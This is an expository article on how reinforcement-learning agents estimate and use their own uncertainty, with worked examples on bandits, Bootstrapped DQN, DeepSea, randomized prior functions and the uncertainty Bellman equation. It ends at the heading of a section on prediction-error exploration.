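# Using an agent's own uncertainty in reinforcement learning: what it gains, what it costs and where it misleads

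## What an agent's uncertainty is and how it is measured

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. It has produced robot controllers, programs that play Go and Atari games and, more recently, language models that solve mathematical problems. At the start the agent does not know how its environment works, so it acts on estimates. Some rest on thousands of tries and others on almost none. An agent that can tell which estimates are well supported can explore what it does not know, stay away from it, pass the decision to somebody else or decline to answer. All of these uses need a number that measures uncertainty, and such numbers vary greatly in quality.

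### States, actions and values

At each step the agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. The environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and action. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, usually a probability distribution over actions.

A simple example is a robot in a corridor of three cells, with a charging dock in the right-hand cell. The robot can move left or right, and an episode ends when it reaches the dock. The dock works four times in five. The reward is 10 when it works and 0 when it fails, and every other move earns 0. Later rewards count for less because each is multiplied by a discount factor, γ = 0.9, once for every step of delay.

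The Q-value of an action is the expected total future reward after taking that action and following the policy from then on. Suppose the policy is always to go right. In the middle cell, moving right has a Q-value of 0.8 × 10 = 8. In the left cell, moving right pays nothing at once but leads to the middle, so its Q-value is 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. Stepping left from the middle and going right ever after is worth 0.9 × 7.2, or about 6.5. All these sums follow one rule, the Bellman equation, which Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, write as

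Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here r is the expected reward for taking action a in state s, P is the probability that the next state is s′, V(s′) is the value of s′ under the policy, and the sum is over all possible next states. For the best possible policy, V(s′) is the highest Q-value of any action available in s′.

A learning agent does not know P, so it learns from experience. After each move, it adds the reward it saw to γ times its current estimate for the next state, and shifts its old estimate toward that target. Updating one estimate from another in this way is called bootstrapping. If the robot's estimate for the middle cell is 5 instead of 8, the target for the left cell is 4.5, and the estimate there moves toward 4.5 even though the true value is 7.2. Errors therefore spread backwards along the corridor. In a small table with known probabilities, they shrink toward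 zero, because each sweep of the Bellman equation multiplies the largest error by at most γ. After 22 sweeps at γ = 0.9, the largest error is less than a tenth of its original size.

Large problems need a neural network instead of the table. The standard example is the Deep Q-Network (DQN), which *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2021) calls the field's most representative algorithm. Training reduces the squared difference between the network's output and a target of the form r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where an older, frozen copy of the network supplies the maximum. The network's errors do not shrink in the orderly way that the table's do.

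### Two kinds of uncertainty

In the middle cell, the robot faces aleatoric uncertainty because the dock fails one time in five. The return is sometimes 10 and sometimes 0, with a variance of 16, and practice does not change that. The robot also faces epistemic uncertainty, because after only three visits it does not know that the success rate is four in five. More visits reduce this second kind. Random rewards are only one source of aleatoric uncertainty. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) also lists random transitions and the randomness of the agent's own policy, which enters the bootstrapped targets.

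An ensemble, meaning several networks trained on the same task, offers a way to separate the two. Each member outputs a mean and a variance for the return of an action. The law of total variance then gives

total variance = average of the members' variances + variance of the members' means

The average variance is the aleatoric part, the noise that the members predict. The variance of the means is the epistemic part, the disagreement between members. If five members predict means of 4, 5, 5, 6 and 10 for a rarely tried action, each with a variance of 16, the aleatoric part is 16, the epistemic part is 4.4 and the total is 20.4. With more data, the means might move closer together, to 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9. The epistemic part would then fall to 0.4, while the aleatoric part stayed at 16.

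When the outputs are probabilities of categories, entropy (a measure of how spread out a distribution is) replaces variance. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) gives the epistemic part as the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. Suppose both networks in one pair give heads a probability of one half, while in another pair one network is certain of heads and the other is certain of tails. Both pairs average to one half, which has an entropy of one bit. That bit is entirely aleatoric for the first pair and entirely epistemic for the second.

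The line between the two kinds of uncertainty is less fixed than the formulas make it look. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either kind depending on the model and what it observes. If the dock had a warning lamp and the robot had a camera, the robot could learn to predict the failures it now has to treat as noise.

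The two are also harder to separate in practice than in the arithmetic. Some agents use a distributional network, which predicts the distribution of returns as a set of quantiles. *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Clements, Van Delft and colleagues, 2019) points out that far from the training data these quantiles are themselves guesses, so their spread mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The paper's remedy is to train two networks on the same targets. Half the average squared difference between matching quantiles estimates the epistemic part. The covariance between the two sets of quantiles estimates the aleatoric part, because it keeps the noise that both networks have learned while their independent errors cancel out.

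### A two-armed bandit by hand

The multi-armed bandit, a problem with one state and several actions, is the simplest setting for seeing how uncertainty matters. Each action is called an "arm", after the arm of a slot machine. Suppose an agent has pulled arm A 100 times, with an average reward of 0.60, and arm B 10 times, with an average of 0.50. An agent that looks only at the averages keeps pulling A and may never find out whether B's average was low by chance.

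UCB1, an algorithm that Peter Auer and colleagues published in 2002, scores each arm by adding a bonus of sqrt(2 ln t / n) to its average reward, where t is the number of pulls so far and n is the number of pulls of that arm. With t = 110, ln t is about 4.70. A's bonus is sqrt(9.40 / 100), or about 0.31, and its score is 0.91. B's bonus is sqrt(9.40 / 10), or about 0.97, and its score is 1.47, so UCB1 pulls B. If B's average reward stayed at exactly 0.50, UCB1 would pull it about 48 times in a row before A's score overtook B's. Favouring an action because its value is uncertain is called optimism.

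The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) justifies the bonus with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages. It assumes that each arm's rewards are independent draws from a distribution that never changes, and that they lie between 0 and 1. The chance that an average of n rewards differs from the arm's true mean by more than the bonus, sqrt(2 ln T / n), is then at most 2/T⁴, where T is the total number of rounds. For T = 110 that is about one in 73 million. The bonus is deliberately large, which is also why B can score 1.47 when no arm can average more than 1. An arm's number of pulls depends on its earlier rewards, so the textbook makes the bound hold for every possible number of pulls at once.

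According to *A Finite-Time Analysis of Multi-armed Bandits Problems with Kullback-Leibler Divergences* (2011), UCB1 pulls each worse arm at most (8/Δ²) ln T + 1 + π²/3 times in expectation over T rounds, where Δ is the gap between that arm's true mean and the best arm's. For a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, the bound is about 11,000 pulls, or 1.1% of the total.

Thompson sampling, introduced in 1933 for a problem in clinical trials, chooses between the same arms at random. The agent keeps a probability distribution over each arm's true success rate, draws one value from each distribution and pulls the arm with the highest draw. If each pull gives a reward of 1 or 0, and the agent starts out treating all success rates as equally likely, an arm's distribution is a beta distribution whose parameters are its successes plus one and its failures plus one. A, with 60 successes in 100 pulls, has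 Beta(61, 41), which is narrow and centred near 0.60. B, with 5 in 10, has Beta(6, 6), which is broad and centred on 0.50. B gets the higher draw, and is therefore pulled, about 26% of the time, whereas UCB1 would always pull B here.

That 26% is also the probability, given the data, that B is the better arm. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three arms. Two have had a thousand tries each, with 600 and 400 successes, and the third has had five tries with two successes. Thompson sampling picks them with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. The common alternative, ε-greedy exploration, takes a random action in a fixed share of rounds, so it explores the second arm, which is almost certainly not the best, as often as the third, which might be.

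### Why a neural network's uncertainty is less reliable

In the bandit, the agent knows n and can calculate its uncertainty from n and the assumptions. A deep network has no equivalent of n. Its weights are shared between states, so training on one state changes the estimates for others, and an agent that sees camera images may never meet exactly the same state twice. The targets are also not independent draws from a fixed distribution, because they contain the network's own estimates (bootstrapping) and the data change whenever the policy does. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) names bootstrapping and this non-stationarity as reasons uncertainty is hard to estimate in reinforcement learning.

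*Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues, 2022) tested four kinds of uncertainty estimate in DQN agents trained on three small control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart. Epistemic uncertainty should fall as an agent gains experience in one environment, but it did so for only one of the four, an evidential network that tracks how densely the training data cover each region. For the ensemble and for dropout (an imitation of an ensemble that needs less compute, explained below), it rose or failed to settle. Both also did poorly at flagging unfamiliar states, even though those states were pure random noise and should have been easy to spot.

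This result conflicts with the reputation of ensembles in ordinary supervised learning, where Gillis and Trappenberg describe them as the de facto gold standard. The tasks were small, so the result does not show that ensembles are unreliable in general, but it does suggest that good performance on fixed datasets is weak evidence of how well a method will work in an agent. Agents that acted on a sample from their epistemic uncertainty learned faster than agents that sampled from their aleatoric uncertainty, even with dropout and the ensemble. An uncertainty estimate can therefore help an agent explore somewhat even if it is useless as a warning.

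### Optimism and pessimism

The five value estimates from before (4, 5, 5, 6 and 10) have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of about 2.1. An optimistic agent adds the two and values the action at 8.1, while a pessimistic agent subtracts the standard deviation and gets 3.9. If the agent knows that a second action is worth 7, the optimistic agent chooses the uncertain action and the pessimistic agent chooses the known one, even though both have the same evidence. Most of the spread comes from one network's estimate of 10. Without it, the mean would be 5 and the standard deviation 0.7, so the optimistic agent would value the uncertain action at only 5.7 and choose the known one.

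Whether an agent should add its uncertainty to an action's estimated value or subtract it depends on what happens after a mistake. An optimistic agent that overrates an action will try it, see a poor result and correct the estimate, which is sensible when a bad attempt does little harm. A pessimistic agent that underrates an action avoids it and may never learn that it was better than estimated. This drawback is worth accepting where a bad action does damage or where the agent can't collect new data. Ma and Lee (2025) note in *EUBRL* that adding a bonus to an unreliable reward estimate can also mislead an optimistic agent, because small errors in the reward spread into the value function. Their algorithm instead uses a weighted average of the estimated reward and the uncertainty, with more weight on the uncertainty when the agent knows less about the action.

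An agent can also treat the two kinds of uncertainty in opposite ways at once. The agent of Clements and colleagues avoids gambles by subtracting a multiple of the aleatoric uncertainty from each action's value, and explores by using the epistemic uncertainty for Thompson sampling. They tested it on a small grid with a cliff. A path along the ledge had an expected return of 4.8, but a gust of wind knocked the agent off with probability 5%. A safe path returned exactly 4. Risk-neutral agents learned to take the ledge, and risk-averse ones learned to take the safe path. The version that estimated aleatoric uncertainty naively, from the spread of one network's quantiles, took longer to find the safe path and fell more often on the way because its estimate was flawed.

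### Where the number comes from

Any number computed from the agent that is meant to say how likely or how large its error is counts as an uncertainty metric. The main families are these:

- Visit counts. Uncertainty falls in proportion to 1/√n. This is cheap and sound, but it needs states that recur.
- Bayesian posteriors. The agent keeps a probability distribution over models or parameters, as Thompson sampling does for the two arms. For neural networks the exact distribution is out of reach, and common approximations capture only one of the many solutions that fit the data.
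- Ensembles. The disagreement between separately trained networks is the estimate. Five networks cost five times as much as one, and *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) warns that the estimate becomes unreliable when the members are too alike.
- Dropout. One network, run several times with random parts switched off, stands in for an ensemble.
- Distributional outputs. The network predicts the spread of returns as well as their mean, which mainly captures aleatoric uncertainty.
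- Evidential outputs. The network predicts, in a single pass, a distribution over possible distributions. According to *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026), the training loss alone does not pin down the epistemic part: models with different estimates can reach the same loss.
- Prediction error. A network learns to predict something about each state, and a large error suggests that the state is new.
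- Policy entropy. The spread of the policy's action probabilities serves as the measure.
- Stated confidence. A language model writes down how sure it is.

Dropout, a common method, began as a training technique. It turns off a random fraction of the network's units at every step, which keeps them from relying too heavily on one another. To estimate uncertainty, the designer leaves dropout on after training, runs the same input through the network perhaps twenty times and takes the variance of the outputs. *When to ASK* (2026), which uses the method to decide when a reinforcement-learning agent should consult a language model, describes the result as an implicit ensemble that needs no additional parameters. But the variance depends on the dropout rate, which the designer usually fixes in advance, so the network loses the same share of its units however many examples it has been trained on.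 Charpentier and colleagues cite a proof that the estimate need not shrink as data accumulate. Gillis and Trappenberg add that dropout tends to understate epistemic uncertainty, especially far from the training data.

Policy entropy is the easiest of these measures to misread. It is zero when the policy always takes the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely, so it measures how spread out the choices are, not how little the agent knows. A robot that knows two routes are equally good can choose between them at random, which gives an entropy of one bit even though it has nothing left to learn. In a state unlike anything in its training, the same robot's network may put 99% probability on one action for no good reason, and the entropy would be only 0.08 bits. As Hao and colleagues explain, many algorithms also add entropy to the training objective so that the agent keeps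 trying diverse actions. The policy's entropy therefore depends partly on how strongly the designer weighted that term.

### How to test an uncertainty metric

The most direct way to check an uncertainty metric is to compare it with the agent's true error. In a simulator, one can estimate this error by running the policy many times from a given state and comparing the average return with the Q-value. The rank correlation between the metric and the error across states then shows whether the agent is more uncertain where it is more wrong. A correlation of 1 means the two orderings are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

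When each outcome is either right or wrong, the usual score for uncertainty estimates is the AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen error has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct answer. Suppose two errors have uncertainties of 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct answers have 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The error has the higher uncertainty in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Assigning uncertainties at random gives 0.5 on average. The AUROC depends only on the order of the uncertainties, so halving all of them doesn't change it.

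Calibration error measures how far a model's stated confidence is from its actual accuracy. To calculate it, one sorts answers into groups by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. For example, if a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 45 right, and gives 40 answers at 60% confidence and gets 24 right, the gaps are 15 points and 0, and the calibration error is 0.6 × 15 = 9 points. A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The model in the example got 69 of 100 answers right, so its calibration error would be zero if it stated 69% confidence every time. Gillis and Trappenberg also caution that the result depends on how one draws the groups, and that a model calibrated on familiar data can remain confidently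 wrong after a distribution shift, when it meets situations unlike those in its training.

An uncertainty metric has to improve decisions, and the fair test is to compare it with a baseline that ignores it. An agent that asks for help in its 10% most uncertain states should do better than one that asks in a random 10%. An agent that uses uncertainty to guide exploration should do better than an otherwise identical ε-greedy agent. In the cliff experiment by Clements and colleagues, for example, the competing algorithms differed only in how they selected actions.

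A metric that passes one of these tests may fail the others. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) compared fourteen methods on image datasets in which several people had labelled every picture. They used the spread of human labels as a reference for the aleatoric part, which let them compute each prediction's avoidable error, the error that a perfect model would not have made. They ranked the methods by how well each identified avoidable error and by how well it did on other standard tasks. On CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty labels per image, the ranking by avoidable error correlated at 0.18 with the ranking for detecting unfamiliar images similar to the training images, and at 0.04 when the unfamiliar images were very different. The correlation was also 0.18 for active learning, where the metric is used to choose which examples to label next. Only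 selective prediction, in which the model abstains on its most uncertain inputs, gave nearly the same ranking, at 0.96.

The true avoidable error, which no real agent could know, was a mediocre guide to which examples to label. On one group of datasets it did about as well as random choice or worse, because a large error in one place does not mean that a label there will help elsewhere. These experiments used image classifiers rather than agents, but reinforcement learning has similar tasks, such as flagging strange states, choosing what to explore and declining to act. Evidence that a metric works for one of these tasks is only weak evidence that it works for the others.

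### Language models as agents

The same terms apply to a language model. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the policy is the model's probability distribution over tokens. The reward typically comes at the end, when a program checks the final answer against a known solution and returns 1 or 0. In a widely used family of methods, the model samples a group of answers to the same question, and the training algorithm compares each reward with the group's average. If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25, so the right answers score +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. The update then makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. When all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the comparison gives no training signal. These methods don't need a Q-value network, so disagreement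 between value estimates isn't available as a measure of uncertainty. The available measures are the token probabilities, the agreement among sampled answers and any confidence the model states.

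## Exploring with many value estimates: Bootstrapped DQN

In the two-armed bandit, an agent that is unsure about an arm can pull it and learn something immediately. In a problem with many states, the agent may have to take dozens of steps to reach something worth learning about, and it may get no reward or information along the way. Deliberately exploring over such distances is called deep exploration. Bootstrapped DQN, an algorithm from 2016, does this with a neural network that keeps several estimates of the Q-values. The agent picks one of these estimates at random at the start of each episode and follows it until the episode ends.

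### The DeepSea grid

*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) isolates the difficulty in a small problem. The agent starts in the top left-hand corner of a grid with N rows and N columns. At every step it drops one row and moves one column left or right, so an episode lasts N steps. Each move right along the diagonal gives a reward of −0.01/N, and moving left gives 0. The bottom right-hand corner holds a reward of 1. To get it, the agent has to move right N times in a row, for a total reward of 0.99. The agent has two actions, and which one moves it right varies from cell to cell, so repeating the same action does not work.

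An agent that moves at random reaches the treasure with probability (1/2)^N, which is one episode in 1,024 on a grid of side 10 and about one in 10¹⁵ on a grid of side 50. An ε-greedy agent does even worse once it has learned that moving right carries a small penalty. If a tenth of its actions are random, it moves right with probability 0.05 at each step and finds the treasure on the grid of side 10 about once in ten trillion episodes. A bonus for actions that teach the agent something immediately doesn't help either. Once the agent knows which button is which in the first cell, it stops moving right there, because doing so brings a penalty and teaches it nothing immediately.

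Now suppose the chest might hold either the treasure or a bomb worth −1, and the agent considers the two equally likely. Before each episode it draws one possibility and acts as if it were true, which is Thompson sampling applied to a whole value function. In half of the episodes it draws the treasure and heads right in every cell whose buttons it knows. In each of those episodes it learns the buttons of at least one more cell on the diagonal, so it can expect to find the chest within 2N episodes, or 100 for a grid of side 50. The agent must keep the same draw for the whole episode. If it drew again at every step, it would head right with probability one half each time, and the expected number of episodes would again grow exponentially with N.

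The problem is now a standard test called DeepSea. *Delightful Exploration* (2026) calls it canonical. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026), which tries to fix how deep networks estimate value uncertainty, uses a 50 × 50 version without rewards to measure how much of the grid an agent visits.

### How Bootstrapped DQN works

With a neural network, an agent can't draw from its exact beliefs about value functions. Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, replace those beliefs with a small set of K estimates. They take an ordinary DQN and split it after the layers that process the image into K separate branches, called heads. Each head outputs its own Q-value for every action. The algorithm takes its name from the statistical bootstrap, a way of finding out how much an estimate varies by recomputing it on random resamples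 of the data. This has nothing to do with bootstrapping of values, although the algorithm does that too. It runs as follows:

1. At the start of an episode, the agent picks one of the K heads at random.
2. Until the episode ends, it takes the action to which that head gives the highest Q-value.
3. After every move, it stores the state, action, reward and next state in a memory that all the heads share. It adds a mask of K random bits, which determines which heads will learn from this move. With four heads, the mask 1, 0, 1, 1 leaves out the second.
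4. At regular intervals, it draws a batch of moves from the memory and trains each head on the moves where its bit is 1. The target for head k is r + γ max Qₖ(s′, a′), and the value of the next state comes from an older, frozen copy of the same head.

Exploration is deep because each head learns from its own estimates. Suppose head 3 overestimates the value of a cell far down the diagonal that the agent has never entered. Its updates spread that overestimate to earlier cells, one step at a time, until an agent that draws head 3 goes toward the distant cell from its first move. If all the heads learned from one averaged target, the other heads' estimates would dilute the overestimate. This works as long as some head overestimates the value of the next unexplored step, and no head needs to start with the correct policy, which would be exponentially unlikely.

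The 2016 paper tests this on chains of up to about a hundred states, where the best policy is to walk to the far end. The other agents used the same network but chose actions differently. One drew a new head at every step, another took a majority vote of the heads, and a third was ε-greedy. Only the agent that kept one head for the whole episode learned the longer chains within the 2,000 episodes allowed.

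### The Atari results

Osband and colleagues then ran the algorithm on 49 Atari games with ten heads, for 200 million frames per game. They had found the masks made little difference, so they set every mask bit to 1 and trained all ten heads on all the data. The Atari agent is therefore an ensemble without a statistical bootstrap. Its heads differ only because each starts from different random weights and learns from its own targets.

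Bootstrapped DQN reached human scores about 30% sooner on average than a DQN with ε-greedy exploration. It averaged 0.41 across 14 games on a measure of the reward collected in the first 20 million frames, compared with 0.35 for the ε-greedy DQN. A variant in which the ten heads made larger updates to the shared layers averaged 0.62, but it sometimes converged early to a mediocre policy.

The best scores hardly changed. In the paper's table of each agent's highest scores, Bootstrapped DQN wins 24 games, the baseline wins 24 and they tie on Pong. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with very rare rewards, Bootstrapped DQN found the first key after 20 million frames, whereas the baseline found no reward in 200 million. But it learned little from the discovery, and its best score was 100 points, compared with a human reference score of 4,753. These results are a decade old and now matter mainly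 as the starting point for later work.

Disagreement among the heads can also serve as a sign of uncertainty. Osband and colleagues noticed in videos of the games that the heads agreed at clearly decisive moments and differed at less important ones. They suggested that this information could be crucial where a poorly understood action is dangerous. Agents that learn from fixed datasets do use ensembles for caution in this way. But the 2016 paper did not measure whether disagreement predicted errors, and ensembles did poorly in the tests by Charpentier and colleagues, which is a reason not to assume that it does.

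### Why heads agree without evidence, and a remedy

An ensemble helps exploration only if its members disagree about places the agent has not seen, and random starting weights don't guarantee that they will. Before a DeepSea agent finds the treasure, it has received only zero rewards and small penalties, so every head learns to predict values close to zero in the visited cells. A network that outputs zero everywhere it has data will often output zero elsewhere too. When that happens, the heads agree that the unvisited cells are worthless. Masks can't fix this, because they only change which of these near-zero rewards each head trains on.

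*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) shows the effect with eleven data points whose one-dimensional inputs run from −1 to 1. The target is 5 at the last point and 0 at the others. A plain ensemble fits the points and has almost no spread anywhere, even far outside the data. With resampling, the members' predictions spread out to the right of the data, because some members were trained without the 5. To the left, where all the nearby targets are 0, the predictions still agree almost perfectly, even far from the data.

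They give each head a second network, the prior, with random weights that never change. The head's Q-value is the sum of the trained network and the prior, and training adjusts the trained network until the sum fits the data. Suppose one head's prior outputs 0.3 in a cell that the agent has visited, where the target is 0. The trained network learns to output −0.3, so the sum is 0. In a cell further on, the prior outputs 0.5 and the trained network, which has no data there, happens to output −0.2. The head's Q-value there is 0.3, far more than the penalty for reaching the cell, so the agent goes there the next time it samples this head. Another head, with a different prior, may have a Q-value of −0.4 for the same cell. Once the agent has visited the cell, training moves both sums toward the true value and the disagreement fades.

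For linear models with Gaussian noise, the paper proves that this recipe, with suitable noise added to the targets, draws exact samples from the Bayesian posterior. No such proof covers deep networks, so the evidence for them comes from experiments. Osband and colleagues ran DeepSea grids of side 5 to 60 with 20 heads, five repeats and up to 500,000 episodes. The heads without priors easily beat ε-greedy exploration but failed on the larger grids. Pulling each head's weights back toward their random starting values, another way to keep the heads different, helped very little. With prior networks, the agent's learning time grew roughly as N³ for a grid of side N. Doubling the side therefore takes about eight times as many episodes, whereas with random moves it takes the square of the original number. An agent with a bonus for rarely visited cells did much worse, even though it was given the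 exact visit counts.

In a harder test, the agent had to swing up a pole hanging from a cart and balance it, with a small penalty for moving the cart and no reward until the pole was upright. Only the agent with priors earned a positive reward. The agents that failed to included D4PG, a strong distributional algorithm at the time, which predicts a spread of returns that does not indicate where to explore.

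The method depends heavily on one setting, the factor that multiplies the prior's output. When it was too small on the pole task, the agent soon concluded that the best policy was to keep still. When it was too large, training took longer to cancel the prior. The size of the disagreement in places without data therefore depends largely on a number the designer chose. That may be good enough for exploration, since the agent soon visits those places, but it makes the disagreement a weak guide to the likely size of an error.

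### Carrying uncertainty backwards: the uncertainty Bellman equation

Separate heads pass uncertainty from later states to earlier ones because each head learns from its own estimates of the later states' values. A single network that outputs a mean and a variance can easily lose that uncertainty. The 2018 paper gives an example with two states, where the first always leads to the second with no reward. If the agent is unsure what the second state is worth, it should be just as unsure about the first. But if training minimises the squared difference between independent draws for the two states, the loss is lowest when the first state's variance is zero.

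O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2017), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, instead add up uncertainty along the agent's path in the same way that the ordinary Bellman equation adds up rewards. With a discount factor, their recursion is

u(s, a) = ν(s, a) + γ² Σ π(a′ | s′) P̄(s′ | s, a) u(s′, a′)

Here u is the variance of the agent's belief about the Q-value, and ν is the local uncertainty, which comes from having tried this action a limited number of times. P̄ is the agent's average estimate of the transition probabilities, π is the policy, and the sum runs over all next states and actions. The discount factor is squared because multiplying a random quantity by γ multiplies its variance by γ². When the agent keeps a table of states, ν is at most a constant divided by the number of times the agent has tried the action.

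Take three states in a row, A, B and C. In each of them the agent can go forward or give up, and going forward from C ends the episode. The agent knows where each action leads but not the average reward for going forward. The rewards have a variance of 1, so ν is 1/n after n tries. The agent has often given up early, and it has gone forward 100 times from A, 10 times from B and once from C. With γ = 0.9, the uncertainty about always going forward works out from the end:

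| State | Tries | Local uncertainty ν | Total uncertainty u | Standard deviation √u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| B | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.91 | 0.95 |
| A | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 + 0.81 × 0.91 ≈ 0.75 | 0.86 |

An agent that estimated its uncertainty in A only from its tries there would get 0.1, the square root of 0.01, and would see no reason to go forward again. The recursion gives an uncertainty of 0.86, and 88% of the corresponding variance comes from C, two steps away.

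Many earlier algorithms also passed uncertainty back, but as a bonus added to the reward, which adds up standard deviations instead of variances. In the example, this gives A an uncertainty of 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.32 + 0.9 × 1), or about 1.19, which is 38% too high. The excess grows with the number of steps. O'Donoghue and colleagues compare a single reward with a chain of H small rewards whose total is equally uncertain, and the chain's bonus is too large by a factor of √H. For ten steps the factor is about 3.2, and the agent has to try the chain ten times as often as the single reward before the two bonuses are equal.

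For Atari, O'Donoghue and colleagues added one extra output per action to a DQN and trained it to predict u. They computed the local uncertainty from the network's last hidden layer, and it is large when a state's features are unlike those the agent has met before with the same action. At each step the agent adds a random multiple of √u to every Q-value and takes the best action. This reduces speed by about 10%, far less than an ensemble does. But the agent draws fresh random numbers at every step, so it lacks the commitment that solves DeepSea.

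The median score over 57 games still rose from 79% of the human level for DQN to 126% for the version that passed uncertainty back 150 steps at a time. The number of games above human level rose from 21 to 35. An agent that used the same local uncertainty as a reward bonus, the most informative comparison, had a median of 77%. The mean score fell from 689% to 440%, but according to the paper, a single game, *Atlantis*, dominates the mean. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent was scoring around 3,000 points by the end of a longer run of 500 million frames, with its exploration setting raised for that game.

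The theory guarantees that u is at least as large as the true variance if the policy is fixed, no state recurs within an episode and the agent can compute ν. Deep reinforcement learning breaks all three conditions, and O'Donoghue and colleagues call the Atari version a heuristic. Even when the conditions hold, u can be too large. In *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* (2023), Luis, Bottero and colleagues applied a later, tighter version of the equation to a small random process and got a variance of 21.3, while the true value was 15.7. The estimate was too large because the equation counts some of the environment's randomness as lack of knowledge. This excess disappears when transitions and policy are deterministic, as in the example with A, B and C. Their corrected recursion gives the exact variance, and agents that used it needed less experience to learn.

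### What each extra head costs

An ensemble needs more memory and training time than a single network. In the 2016 Atari agent, the ten heads shared the image-processing layers, but each had its own copy of the remaining layers. Going by the layer sizes in the paper, those remaining layers hold about 95% of a DQN's weights, so the ten-head network is nearly ten times as large as a plain DQN. Training time rose by less than 20%, because one pass through the network trains all the heads. Prior functions add another network for every head, although these need no training. Larger ensembles did better in both the Atari and the DeepSea experiments, but a few heads were enough to get most of the benefit.

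Vashishtha (2026), in *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution*, tries to avoid the ensemble by retraining a single network between episodes. Each time, the algorithm puts new random weights on the observed moves and adds invented moves drawn from a prior, which serve the same purpose as the random prior networks. The agent then uses the resulting value function for the whole episode. This method solved DeepSea grids with sides of up to 50.

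### The curse of diversity

Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) identified a less obvious drawback of Bootstrapped DQN in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, which examined how well each member of an ensemble performs on its own. They trained Bootstrapped DQN with ten fully separate networks on 55 Atari games, for 200 million frames and with five repeats, and compared it with a single agent trained on the same number of frames. They also trained ensembles on four simulated robot tasks, with 30 repeats. After training, they tested each ensemble in two ways. In one test, the members acted together, by majority vote in the games and by averaging their actions in the robot tasks. In the other, a single randomly chosen member played each episode.

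The individual members did worse than the lone agent in most of the Atari games and in three of the four robot tasks. Acting together often, but not always, made up for the loss. In most of the games where the voting ensemble beat the lone agent, its members did clearly worse than that agent when playing alone. Most of the ensemble's advantage in those games therefore came from voting at test time, which has little to do with exploration. The 2016 paper also used a vote for its Atari evaluations, so its scores could not show whether individual members did worse.

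Lin and colleagues attribute the loss to the training data. In an ensemble of ten, each member plays a tenth of the episodes but learns from all of them, so nine tenths of its data come from other policies. An agent training alone that overestimates an action's value can correct the estimate by trying the action, but an ensemble member can do this only in its own tenth of the episodes, and the other members may never take that action.

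To test this explanation, they trained agents in pairs. In each pair, an active agent played 90% of the episodes and a passive one played 10%, but both learned from the same batches of data. The passive agent performed much worse. The gap between them was about as large as the gap between the lone agent and an ensemble member, and the two gaps tended to be large in the same games. Since both agents learned from the same data, the difference in performance must come from which agent had produced it. This is good evidence that the mechanism is strong enough to explain the loss.

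Exploring with an ensemble may still be useful. The ensemble members did better than the passive agents, even though their data came from a larger number of policies other than their own, and Lin and colleagues think the wider range of experience helped. Atari is also a mild test of exploration. As the 2016 paper points out, small rewards in many of these games guide the agent towards a good policy, so it can get quite far with random moves. On a large DeepSea grid, random moves almost never reach the treasure, and sharing data can't worsen the results of an agent that would never find it alone.

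Several obvious fixes failed or helped only partly. A larger memory of past moves helped in two of the robot tasks but hardly at all in most of the Atari games tested. It did not help to switch members at every step or to ensure that at least half of each member's training data was its own. Random masks made performance worse. Smaller ensembles and shared layers improved the individual members but also made them more alike, so voting helped less.

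The remedy that worked, Cross-Ensemble Representation Learning (CERL), gives each member extra outputs that predict the Q-values of all the other members. With ten members, each network has one main output for its own values and nine auxiliary ones. The auxiliary outputs never choose an action. They force the network's inner layers to represent what matters for the other policies as well, which is meant to help it learn more from the others' data. On a simulated humanoid, CERL cut the gap between a lone agent and an ensemble member from roughly 3,000 points to about 500. With voting or averaging, it also beat both the lone agents and the ordinary ensembles overall. It adds at most 5% to the number of weights in the Atari networks and almost nothing to the running time. But it requires separate networks, which need more computation than heads with shared layers. On Lin and colleagues' hardware,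 one Atari run took about two days for a lone agent, three for ten heads with shared image layers and three and a half for ten separate networks.

The same tension has since appeared in a different family of methods, in which a leader policy learns partly from the experience of several followers. According to *Rethinking Policy Diversity in Ensemble Policy Gradient in Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), followers that differ too much from the leader produce data the leader can hardly use and make its training less stable. The paper's method therefore limits this difference.

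## Exploring by prediction error: random network distillation and the noisy television

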